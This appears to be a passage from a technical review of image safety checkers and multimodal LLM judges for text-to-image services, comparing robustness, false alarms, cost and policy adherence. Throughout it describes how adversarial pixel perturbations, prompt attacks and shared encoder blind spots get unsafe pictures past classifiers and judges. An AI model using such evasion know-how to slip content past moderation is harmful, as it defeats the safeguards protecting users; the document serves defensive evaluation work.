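The robust encoder that did best in their pornography test needed no labels in training. Its inner problem is to find the perturbation that moves a picture's embedding furthest from where the original CLIP put it:

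max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the one being trained. The training pictures came from ImageNet, so a developer can train such an encoder without collecting prohibited images. The table compares this encoder with ordinary CLIP and with an encoder trained on ImageNet's labels. The attack used a budget of 8/255, twice the training budget.

| Encoder | Pornography labelled correctly | Safe pictures labelled correctly | Pornography, after attack | Safe pictures, after attack |
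|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6% | 89.4% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Robust, trained without labels | 92.2% | 88.6% | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| Robust, trained with labels | 79.0% | 74.2% | 70.4% | 46.6% |

Training without labels reduced accuracy on safe pictures by less than a percentage point. But the share of safe pictures that the detector classified as pornographic, rather than in its middle category, rose from 4.0% to 7.2%, an increase that a busy service would notice.

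The attacker in this test calculated the perturbations on the robust encoder itself, so they knew about the defence, but not which labelled pictures the detector used for comparison. Croce and colleagues also found that an attack without gradients did no better on their similarity tests, which makes it less likely that the encoder resisted attack only because training had flattened its gradients.

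The robust encoder still works with CLIP's text encoder, so a developer could probably use it in a checker like Stable Diffusion's after setting new thresholds. This would help most with uploads and reposted pictures, where users control the pixels. It wouldn't add categories missing from the checker's list, and there is little reason to expect it to help with small figures in busy scenes.

Some retrained versions of CLIP are meant for jobs other than checking. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) moves unsafe pictures and texts towards safe ones with similar meanings, and improves general accuracy by 8% over earlier retraining of this kind. That may suit a search engine, but a checker needs unsafe pictures to stay distinct. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes CLIP's text encoder robust. For some altered captions, Stable Diffusion's checker flagged pictures made with this encoder less often than pictures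 made with an encoder designed to avoid unsafe content. This changes the generator, however, and Ahn and Jung report in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (2025) that one method of adversarially training generators made harmless pictures measurably worse.

### Espresso: comparing with acceptable concepts too

Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, changed the rule that a CLIP-based checker applies. Stable Diffusion's checker asks whether a picture is close enough to a forbidden concept. Espresso compares the picture with a forbidden concept, u, and an acceptable one, a, such as "violence" and "peaceful":

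score = exp(100 cos(v, u)) / [exp(100 cos(v, u)) + exp(100 cos(v, a))]

A score above 0.5 means the picture's embedding, v, is closer to the forbidden concept, so Espresso replaces the picture. The factor of 100 magnifies small differences, so similarities of 0.22 and 0.19 give a score of 0.95.

The comparison removes one weakness of fixed thresholds. In the earlier example, repainting a photograph lowered its similarity to a forbidden concept from 0.22 to 0.197, just below a threshold of 0.20. If its similarity to the acceptable concept was 0.15, repainting would lower that too, to 0.134. The picture would still be closer to the forbidden concept, so Espresso would block it. This only works if the new style is unrelated to both concepts.

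The acceptable concept has to be chosen carefully. For nudity, Das and colleagues used "clean" instead of "clothed", because with "clothed" the filter blocked pictures that showed only a little bare skin. They then trained CLIP to push the acceptable and unacceptable concepts further apart, using ten prompts for each and one picture per prompt. Training took about nine minutes on one graphics card, and the filter added about 0.01% to generation time.

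They compared Espresso with MultiHeaded, adapting existing attacks to the filter where necessary. The attackers had full access to the filter but could change only the prompt, as on a hosted service. The table shows misses without an attack and under whichever of five attacks worked best.

| Category | MultiHeaded, no attack | Espresso, no attack | MultiHeaded, best attack | Espresso, best attack |
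|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39% | 14% | 95% | 40% |
| Violence | 90% | 20% | 91% | 38% |
| Disturbing | 89% | 53% | 100% | 70% |
| Hateful | 100% | 42% | 100% | 37% |

Espresso did better in every category but still missed more than a third of the pictures under the most effective attack. The pictures without an attack came from I2P prompts. Jin and colleagues found over a third of those prompts harmless or irrelevant, so some of the "misses" on these pictures were probably correct decisions. That may also be why Espresso appears to miss fewer hateful pictures under attack than without one.

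The false-alarm rates are harder to trust. On ordinary captions, Espresso wrongly blocked 1% of pictures for nudity and 8% for violence, while MultiHeaded wrongly blocked 1% for each. But in the experiment Das and colleagues used to choose their training settings, the violence filter blocked 50% of pictures made from captions in the same collection. The delivered pictures also scored far lower on matching their captions for violence (0.59) than for nudity (0.94), which fits the 50% figure better than the 8%. Das and colleagues left harmless pictures close to the boundary for future work.

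### What Espresso's certificate covers

Das and colleagues also proved that small enough changes can't alter Espresso's verdict. Suppose the filter gives a picture a score m above the threshold of 0.5. Then no change δ to the picture's embedding can get it past the filter if

‖δ‖ ≤ [2m / (100 + 2m)] × ‖v‖

The score can't exceed 1, so m is at most 0.5 and the guarantee covers changes of at most 1/101 of the embedding's length, or about 1%. The embeddings had an average length of 17, and Das and colleagues put the largest certified change at about 0.15. Acceptable and unacceptable pictures were at least 7 apart, more than 40 times the size of that change.

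The guarantee concerns changes to the embedding, which users can't edit directly. It doesn't cover faint changes to pixels, because these can move an embedding much further than 1%, as attacks on ordinary CLIP show. It also doesn't cover a new prompt, which produces a new picture with its own embedding, or a prohibited picture that Espresso already passes. Das and colleagues call the bound loose and expect the filter to be more robust in practice, but they base this on their attack tests, not on the proof.

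### Cleaning the picture first

Input purification tries to remove any perturbation from the image before it reaches the classifier, which is left unchanged. One version adds a little random noise, which drowns out the calculated perturbation, and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

Das and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that denoising helps. They perturbed pictures until Espresso passed them, then searched for prompts that would make the generator reproduce those pictures. Espresso blocked all the pictures these prompts produced. They think this is partly because the prompts captured the original pictures only roughly and partly because the generator's denoising removes such perturbations. The test was preliminary, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

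A hosted text-to-image service therefore already gets some purification, so cleaning the finished picture again would probably add little. Purification is more useful for uploaded images. But *Mirage* shows that a perturbed upload can still change what the generator draws, and cleaning the output can't undo that.

Purification methods that need little computation have performed poorly. In Shi and colleagues' tests of guards that raise false alarms, compression and smoothing helped only a little, and when Li and colleagues let attackers respond to noise filters on commercial services, the filters often failed. A diffusion model should remove more, but it needs extra computation for every upload and may blur small details that a checker needs. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can also account for it when computing the attack, so a test without such attackers will overstate the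 benefit.

### Checking before the picture is finished

A diffusion model determines much of an image's content in its early steps. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) notes that changing the prompt in later steps has little effect on the result, and uses the generator's early internal features to detect unsafe content.

Other methods estimate the finished picture from a half-finished one. Many recent generators move from noise at time t = 0 to a finished latent at t = 1, predicting at each step a direction of travel, d. If the direction stayed the same for the rest of the way, the latent would end at

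x̂ = x + (1 − t) d

where x is the current latent. The generator has already calculated d, so the estimate costs almost nothing. *InGuard* gives it to a classifier trained to read latents. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, instead turn the current latent into a rough picture 128 pixels wide, using a simple linear formula in place of the decoder, and smooth away some of the noise. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* doesn't use a picture at all. Many generators run twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and the method compares the internal values of the two runs.

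| Method | When it decides | Result | Attack prompts in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Step 20 of 50 | F1 of 0.86 to 0.90 on generators used in training, 0.74 to 0.88 on four others | None |
| *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* | Step 15 of 50 | Caught 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts, with 5% false alarms | Ready-made collections |
| *InGuard* | About halfway | Safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% | None |

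None of these attackers knew about the defence. The attack prompts in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* were written to defeat other systems. *InGuard*'s safety rate also includes the effect of a prompt check and a step that edits risky prompts. Without any guardrail, only 31% to 77% of its pornographic test prompts produced pornographic pictures, depending on the generator, so the safety rate includes some prompts that would have been harmless anyway.

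An operator can't rely on its usual checker for half-finished pictures. Falconsai's classifier flagged every one in Yang and colleagues' tests. The researchers' own detector, trained on noisy pictures, had an F1 of about 0.75 in the early steps and 0.95 at the end. At step 20, it still missed about a third of the unsafe pictures from two of the generators it hadn't been trained on. An early check therefore makes more sense as an addition to the final check than as a replacement.

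Stopping prohibited requests early also saves little computation if they are rare. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* cut generation time by over 60% for the requests it stopped. But if one request in 1,000 is prohibited, skipping the last 35 of 50 steps for those requests saves 0.07% of the service's denoising. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, refusing harmless requests would save about 3.5%, and fewer than 2% of the stopped requests would be prohibited. It would be better to let a suspicious picture finish and then examine it more carefully.

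### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose that an operator runs two checkers and blocks a picture if either flags it. A prohibited picture gets through only if both miss it:

joint miss rate = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checkers each miss 10% of unsafe images and their errors are independent, the joint miss rate is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the second checker misses half of the images the first misses, the joint rate is 10% × 50%, or 5%. If both miss exactly the same images, the joint rate stays at 10%.

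Combining checkers increases false alarms. If two checkers each wrongly block 2% of permitted pictures, and do so independently, together they block 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. In a million pictures of which 1,000 are prohibited, adding the second checker blocks about 19,600 more permitted pictures. If the checkers also miss prohibited pictures independently, the second catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed, which is about 220 needless blocks for each additional catch. If the second misses half of those 100, it catches 50, and the ratio rises to about 390.

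If the two checkers' errors are independent, blocking only the pictures that both flag lowers false alarms to 0.04% but raises misses to 19%. An operator can also pass pictures that neither checker flags, block those that both flag, and send disagreements to a person or a slower multimodal judge. With independent errors, about 3.9% of permitted pictures would need that extra review.

On pictures that people actually use to evade checks, results are closer to what we would expect if checkers shared the same errors, and sometimes worse. The four commercial detectors all missed the same altered advertisements on Chinese platforms nearly twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Public detectors also missed most of the explicit pictures that Kharlapenko and colleagues got past DALL·E 3's safeguards. But LAION's detector caught most of the few that got past Nano Banana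 2, so pairing the right checkers may help a lot.

Calculated perturbations transfer less well between checkers. Croce and colleagues combined LAION's detector with one built on their robust encoder, blocking a picture if either flagged it:

| Detector | Pornography missed | Pornography missed, after attack | Safe pictures blocked | Safe pictures blocked, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 0.4% | 71.8% | 1.8% | 86.9% |
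| Robust encoder | 1.6% | 17.2% | 7.8% | 43.6% |
| Both | 0.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 90.7% |

If the two detectors' errors were independent, their joint miss rate after the attack would be 12.3%, slightly above the 9.0% observed. The researchers attacked each detector separately and counted a joint miss if both attacks succeeded. A real attacker would need a single perturbation that fooled both detectors, which is harder. Without an attack, the robust detector missed half of the images that LAION's detector missed, but that result is based on only one or two images.

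The last two columns show that combining the detectors blocks more safe pictures by mistake. (The combined false-alarm rate of 10.4% is higher than the sum of the separate rates, 1.8% and 7.8%, so one of the reported figures must be slightly off.) Combining them also makes it easier for an attacker to cause false alarms deliberately, because fooling either detector is enough. After the attack, the pair wrongly blocked 90.7% of safe pictures, compared with 43.6% for the robust detector alone.

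For a hosted generator, where users can't perturb the finished picture, 5% is therefore a more sensible planning figure than 1%. Another reason for caution is that the method in *Mirage* got past three differently built checkers, though not necessarily with the same pictures. The second checker should use a different encoder and different training labels. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, trains a small early check to imitate a fuller one that turns an estimate of the finished picture into pixels and judges those. The small check will tend to miss what the fuller one misses, so running both would add little.

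### Limits on attempts and feedback

A service can also make each failed attempt less useful and more laborious for the attacker. It can give the same short refusal whichever layer blocked the request, and keep scores and thresholds private. Honest users then learn less about what went wrong, so they need a way to appeal.

Early checks can undermine this, because a request stopped at step 15 fails sooner than one blocked at the end. To hide the difference, the service would have to delay the refusal, though it would still save the computation.

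Limiting attempts helps even when the attacker learns nothing from them. In the earlier example of a checker that misses 5% of attempts, 20 attempts gave a 64% chance of at least one success. If the service suspends the account at the third block, the chance is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A fixed limit also catches innocent people. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who makes 200 harmless pictures has a 32% chance of being blocked at least three times. The share of requests that are blocked separates the two users much better, because it is 95% for the attacker and about 1% for the innocent user. Reviewers can start with accounts where that share is unusually high and look at the pictures before suspending anyone. An attacker can spread the attempts over several accounts or mix them with harmless requests, so the service also needs to look for links between accounts and repeated attempts at the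 same subject.

### Retesting after release

A checker can perform worse when the generator or users' requests change, even if the checker itself stays the same. NudeNet did much worse against *Mirage* when the researchers switched to a larger generator, and Yang and colleagues' detector missed more pictures from some generators it hadn't trained on. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* sets its threshold with a rule that limits false alarms, but the limit holds only while harmless requests resemble the 200 in its calibration set. An operator should retest after changing the generator, adding a feature such as image uploads, or noticing a change in what users ask for. The tests should include new attacks designed for the current system and a fixed set of pictures to show whether an update has made anything worse.

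Tests on real traffic are harder because misses are rare. If one picture in 1,000 is prohibited and the checker catches 95% of them, only about one in 20,000 of the pictures it passes is prohibited. A random sample of 10,000 passed pictures would contain half a miss on average. Reviewers will find more by sampling heavily from pictures just below the threshold, from accounts with many blocks and from cases where two checkers disagree. They also need a random sample of the rest, because a checker with no category for violence may give a gory picture a very low score. To estimate the overall miss rate, the operator has to correct for how heavily each group was sampled.

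## Multimodal models as judges of generated images

A multimodal judge is a language model that reads an image alongside a written policy. If a retest shows that the judge misses a whole category of images, the operator can add a sentence to the policy. With an ordinary classifier, the operator would have to collect and label new images and retrain it. But the judge may not follow the new sentence, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how often judges follow such additions.

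### From policy to verdict

*SingGuard* (2026), which presents a family of open judges from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes the procedure in detail. The judge receives the picture, any accompanying text and a policy of separate rules. In its slow mode, it describes the picture, then marks each rule in turn as hit, not hit or not applicable, and gives its evidence. If the picture breaks a rule, the verdict is "unsafe" and the category is the rule's title. The judge should answer "safe" only after checking every rule and finding no hit.

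Suppose a policy bans weapons, and bans nudity except in medical teaching. Given a generated diagram of a breast examination, the judge should mark the weapons rule as not violated, identify both the bare breast and the medical setting, and allow the image. A nudity detector can report the bare breast but not the medical setting.

SingGuard also has a fast mode, which gives the verdict and category without any reasoning. Its hybrid mode starts with one word, "safe" or "unsafe", and goes on to reason only if the model is unsure. The confidence in that word is

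confidence = p(word chosen) / [p(safe) + p(unsafe)]

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the word. With 0.54 for "unsafe" and 0.36 for "safe", the confidence is 0.60. If the operator requires 0.90, the judge carries on and checks the rules. An operator can also treat these probabilities as a score and set a blocking threshold, as with any other classifier.

A judge's written reasons may not explain its verdict. SingGuard's developers worried that once a model had written "safe", its reasoning might only justify that answer, so they adjusted the training to let the final answer differ from the first. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that another reasoning judge paid little attention to the image when it gave its verdict, though the paper cautions that low attention doesn't prove the judge ignored the image. Written reasons may still help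 a human reviewer find the relevant rule quickly.

### What a written policy can fix

Missing categories are the easiest failure to fix, because adding a rule against gore, for example, is enough to make a judge check for it. But the operator has to think of the rule first. SingGuard's judges may pass a harmful picture that no active rule covers, such as an election fake when the policy omits that category.

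Judges can also consider context, including words in the picture. Facebook's Hateful Memes collection tests whether a model can interpret words and image together. On this collection, *SingGuard* reports F1 scores of 0.88 for GPT-5.1, 0.87 for GuardReasoner-VL (an open judge that writes out its reasoning), and 0.65 for Llama Guard 3 Vision.

A policy still can't supply facts that the picture doesn't show, such as whether someone consented to it, or restore detail lost when the judge's software shrinks the picture.

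A more detailed policy can also make a model's judgments more accurate. GPT-4V's overall F1 on UnsafeBench was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.68 and 0.71 with two prompts that defined the prohibited content. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to a short list of labels roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. An operator who writes only "no nudity" should therefore expect the model to block many images needlessly.

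### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA as a judge and called it PerspectiveVision. They trained it on 80% of UnsafeBench's images, including both web images and generated ones. They shuffled the categories in each written policy and left out some irrelevant ones, so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed list. The table compares PerspectiveVision's F1 scores with those of GPT-4V and two simpler classifiers they trained on CLIP embeddings.

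| Test images | PerspectiveVision | GPT-4V | Linear probes | Learned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench, held-out part | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.859 | 0.687 |
| Images with moral ratings | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.365 | 0.623 |
| AI-generated images | 0.675 | 0.577 | 0.654 | 0.500 |
| NudeNet's images | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.948 | 0.924 | 0.801 | 0.971 |
| Violent behaviour | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.740 | 0.931 |
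| Reported average, five outside datasets | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.752 | 0.802 |

PerspectiveVision's lead over GPT-4V on outside datasets is tiny. Plain averages of the five scores come to 0.815 and 0.789, so the reported averages must have been calculated differently. The result is still useful because anyone can run PerspectiveVision on their own machines.

The linear probes did best on images like those they had trained on and worst elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that a language model helps a judge cope with unfamiliar images, because the learned prompts, which have no language model behind them, beat PerspectiveVision on three of the five outside datasets. PerspectiveVision's advantage over the learned prompts comes almost entirely from the AI-generated images. Those images matter most for an output checker, but PerspectiveVision's F1 on them was only 0.675.

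PerspectiveVision's robust accuracy was 0.952 on UnsafeBench's test images, while the untuned LLaVA's was 0.666 on generated images and 0.725 on web images. These figures average four kinds of perturbation, including random noise, which barely affects any classifier. Excluding the noise widens the gap, with PerspectiveVision at 0.941 and the untuned LLaVA at 0.568 on generated images and 0.651 on web images. The attacks used a small perturbation budget of 0.01 and at most 100 steps, and a later test with a larger budget had a very different result.

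### The same picture under different policies

In UnsafeBench, each picture has one correct label, so a judge can score well while ignoring the policy. To test whether judges adapt to different policies, Piao and colleagues built SafeEditBench, a set of pictures labeled under five invented policies. They took about 60 unsafe pictures and used an image editor to make a safe version of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera, so a judge can't rely on the general look of the scene.

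They then trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. After training on example answers for the most permissive policy, the model was 100% accurate under that policy and had an F1 of 0 under the other four. The permissive policy counts every picture as safe, so the model had seen only one answer and learned to repeat it, though Piao and colleagues take the result as evidence that guard models overfit to the policy they are trained on. Training on the strictest policy raised F1 under that policy from 0.70 to 0.84 and changed the scores under the other policies by less than 7 points.

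A comparison of two models trained on the same data is better evidence. QwenGuard, a version of the open guard LlavaGuard, learned by imitating example answers. It scored 0.846 on LlavaGuard's own test but 0.436 on UnsafeBench. Piao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching the right verdict under the policy it was given. Their model scored 0.718 on LlavaGuard's test and 0.624 on UnsafeBench. When the policy allowed historical displays of firearms, QwenGuard blocked an image of a revolver in a museum, while their model allowed it.

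On SafeEditBench, however, the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 0.487, ahead of LlavaGuard (0.442), ShieldGemma 2 (0.275) and the reinforcement-learning model (0.456). Only a version trained on edited pairs of pictures did better, with 0.494. The benchmark has so few pictures that this lead could easily be due to chance.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *PolicyShiftGuard*, with 265 pictures and 2,000 combinations of picture and policy. The policies resemble real ones, such as rules for medical education, news or family products. The test paired cases where one policy allowed a picture and another prohibited it, and counted a pair as correct only if the judge got both verdicts right.

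| Judge | F1 | Pairs right | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.769 | 72.1% | 0.16 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.706 | 50.6% | 6.0 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 45.5% | 1.0 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.398 | 18.8% | 1.1 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 0.579 | 10.5% | 3.3 s |
| QwenGuard-7B | 0.392 | 9.6% | 0.21 s |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.361 | 4.5% | 0.13 s |
| SafeGuard-VL (reinforcement learning only) | 0.510 | 4.0% | 0.15 s |
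| Llama Guard 4 | 0.196 | 1.6% | 0.28 s |

Tossing a coin for each verdict would get 25% of pairs right, and giving the same verdict under every policy would get none. The five guard models in the lower half of the table scored between 1.6% and 10.5%, so their verdicts mostly depended on the picture rather than the policy. These five include SafeGuard-VL, even though Piao and colleagues built it to adapt to changes of policy.

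PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues trained themselves, learned from matched examples. Each had one picture, a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it. If s is the model's score for "unsafe", the training adds the penalty

max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)])

which disappears only when the score under the blocking policy is higher by at least a margin m. Without this penalty, the model's F1 fell from 0.769 to 0.592.

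PolicyShiftGuard was trained on policies in the same style as half of the test policies. On the other half, which it hadn't seen, its F1 was 0.670, below Gemini 3 Flash's 0.742, though it got more of the pairs right than Gemini did. People who did the same task were 89% accurate, compared with 78% for PolicyShiftGuard and 74% for Gemini.

### Comparing open guard models

Published scores for open guards vary so much between studies that a ranking from any single study means little. The table gives the F1 scores that two papers report for the same four guards on UnsafeBench.

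| Guard | *SingGuard* | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.842 | 0.389 to 0.480 |
| SafeGuard-VL (reinforcement learning only) | 0.691 | 0.624 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.532 | 0.473 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.485 | 0.071 |

The most likely explanation is that the researchers gave the model different instructions or extracted a verdict from its answer in different ways. A program that blocked every image would score about 0.57 if the test set had the same proportion of unsafe images as the full dataset. ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4 scored lower than that in both studies. GPT-5.1 (0.543) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.496) also scored lower in *SingGuard*'s tests, while LlavaGuard scored slightly higher (0.578). SingGuard's own 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.800, but its developers had trained it on other images from UnsafeBench.

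The Llama Guard models seem a poor choice for checking images on their own. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations about images, had an F1 of 0.0025 on photographs of weapons and 0.19 on violence in *SingGuard*'s tests. LlavaGuard, a model built for images, scored 0.92 and 0.99 on the same two categories. On random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, while the general model it was built from had 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy didn't close the gap.

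Many of these benchmarks contain mostly web images. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares automated moderation systems with human labels on 1,500 generated images. The systems were usually right when they flagged an image, but they missed a substantial share of the harmful ones. They did especially badly on stereotypes and hate speech.

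### Cost, speed and accuracy now

Majumdar and colleagues paid $17 to $63 to run GPT-5.6 over their 4,000 posts, depending on the length of the policy, and $26 to $49 to run Gemini 3.5. That is about $4 to $16 per 1,000 posts, whereas GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes for 1,000 images in the UnsafeBench tests. The posts contained text and sometimes several images, so the cost per post is only a rough guide to the cost per picture. At the GPT-5.6 prices, checking 4 billion pictures a week would cost $17 million to $63 million a week, though a company running its own model would presumably pay less.

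An open model avoids the fees but needs hardware. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy, so checking 4 billion pictures a week would take about 8,100 copies of the same set-up running constantly. Smaller judges are much faster. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that accepts custom policies and judges an image with its text in 76 milliseconds, compared with 118 for Llama Guard 4.

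Written reasoning accounts for much of the delay. In Song and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of pairs that an untuned 35-billion-parameter Qwen model got right from 18.6% to 29.8%, but increased the time per decision from 0.12 to 13 seconds. It lowered their own trained model's F1 from 0.769 to 0.646. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that a guard that gave only a label judged chatbot replies better than a reasoning guard did, with about 150 times lower latency. So reasoning seems most useful for a general model applying an unfamiliar policy. An operator could run a 0.12-second check on every picture and use reasoning only for the doubtful ones. If 5% of all pictures needed another 13 seconds, the average would be about 0.8 seconds.

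Accuracy on ordinary traffic is still modest. Among 1,000 random Bluesky posts, people judged 27 to be unsafe. Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others, for an F1 of 0.60. Gemma 4 had an F1 of 0.52 and GPT-5.6 0.41. Bluesky's own moderation raised no false alarms but caught only 12% of the unsafe posts, for an F1 of 0.22. None of the models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations. These figures are imprecise because only 27 posts were unsafe, but few other benchmarks measure accuracy on traffic in which violations are rare.

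### Small changes to pixels

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether faint changes to a picture could make judges rate it as safer. The attacker could edit the picture but not the policy or the judge's instructions. Changes were limited to 8/255, about three times the limit in UnsafeBench. The table shows the average safety ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100, that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 750 unsafe pictures when the attacker had access to the model's weights.

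| How the judge rates the picture | Unaltered | Random noise | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several yes-or-no questions | 32.1 | 29.5 | 60.2 |
| One yes-or-no question | 46.5 | 45.0 | 86.2 |
| Policy split into conditions | 81.8 | 82.1 | 98.7 |
| Short request for a rating | 27.9 | 33.1 | 83.3 |
| Rating under a detailed policy | 11.2 | 11.3 | 54.9 |

The detailed policy gave the lowest ratings both before and after the attack, which is another reason to write one. Splitting the policy into conditions did badly even on unaltered pictures. GPT-5.4, however, caught far more harmful pictures when Zhu and colleagues split its policy, so the benefit of splitting may depend on the model. The ratings are averages, and the number of pictures that would pass depends on the operator's threshold.

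PerspectiveVision's safety score rose from 26.5 to 60.7 when attackers altered the pictures using changes computed on LLaVA-1.5, without using PerspectiveVision's weights. These scores match 199 and 455 of the 750 pictures, so they are probably the percentages it called safe. If it still missed the same 199 after the attack, it kept only 295 of its 551 correct verdicts, or 54%. Its robust accuracy of 0.952 is therefore a poor guide to its performance under larger budgets.

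Commercial judges may be harder to fool this way. Wang and colleagues altered pictures using Qwen2.5-VL and sent them to GPT-5, whose ratings rose by less than one point out of 100, though they describe the attack as successful. The test covered image quality, not safety.

In another test of quality ratings, using a diffusion model to remove noise from the picture before it was rated cut an inflated rating from 89.0 to 79.3, close to the unaltered picture's 75.4. Compression, blurring and cropping also lowered the rating, but an attack designed to withstand them still produced ratings of 88 to 91. As with other checkers, the danger of attacks, including those meant to cause false alarms, is greatest for uploaded and reposted pictures.

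### Does a shared encoder mean shared errors?

A judge's language model works from the output of an image encoder, often a public one such as CLIP's. Some generators also use CLIP, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, which process the prompt with its text encoder. A judge and a generator that use parts of the same model may share weaknesses, so the judge may approve the unsafe images that an attacker steers the generator towards.

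Some evidence supports this. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, *Mirage*'s CLIP-based attack got past the CLIP-based checker most often. Changes computed on LLaVA-1.5 also fooled PerspectiveVision, a closely related model. Reasoning can't restore detail that the encoder has lost. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that its label-only guard's precision fell from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on images. The reasoning guard's internal representations also separated safe from unsafe cases less clearly on images than on text. The paper suggests that the image encoders, which the developers of both guards left unchanged in training, may be the cause.

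But two systems that use the same encoder can make different mistakes. LLaVA did much better than Stable Diffusion's checker on UnsafeBench's generated sexual images, though both use CLIP's image encoder. One likely reason is that LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each patch of the image, while the checker uses only a single embedding of the whole image.

Models with different encoders may also make the same errors, because developers train many models on similar web data. When Song and colleagues had three models record facts about their pictures, all three agreed on 97.5% of the entries. But people's judgments matched the verdicts based on those entries only 88% to 90% of the time. People probably caused some of the mismatches by making mistakes, but the models may have caused others by sharing the same error.

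None of these studies uses the same human-labelled pictures to compare judges that share an encoder with the generator against judges that don't. An operator could do this with its own generator by measuring how often a checker with a different encoder catches unsafe pictures that the judge misses. The test should include pictures from deliberate attacks, where shared blind spots would matter most.
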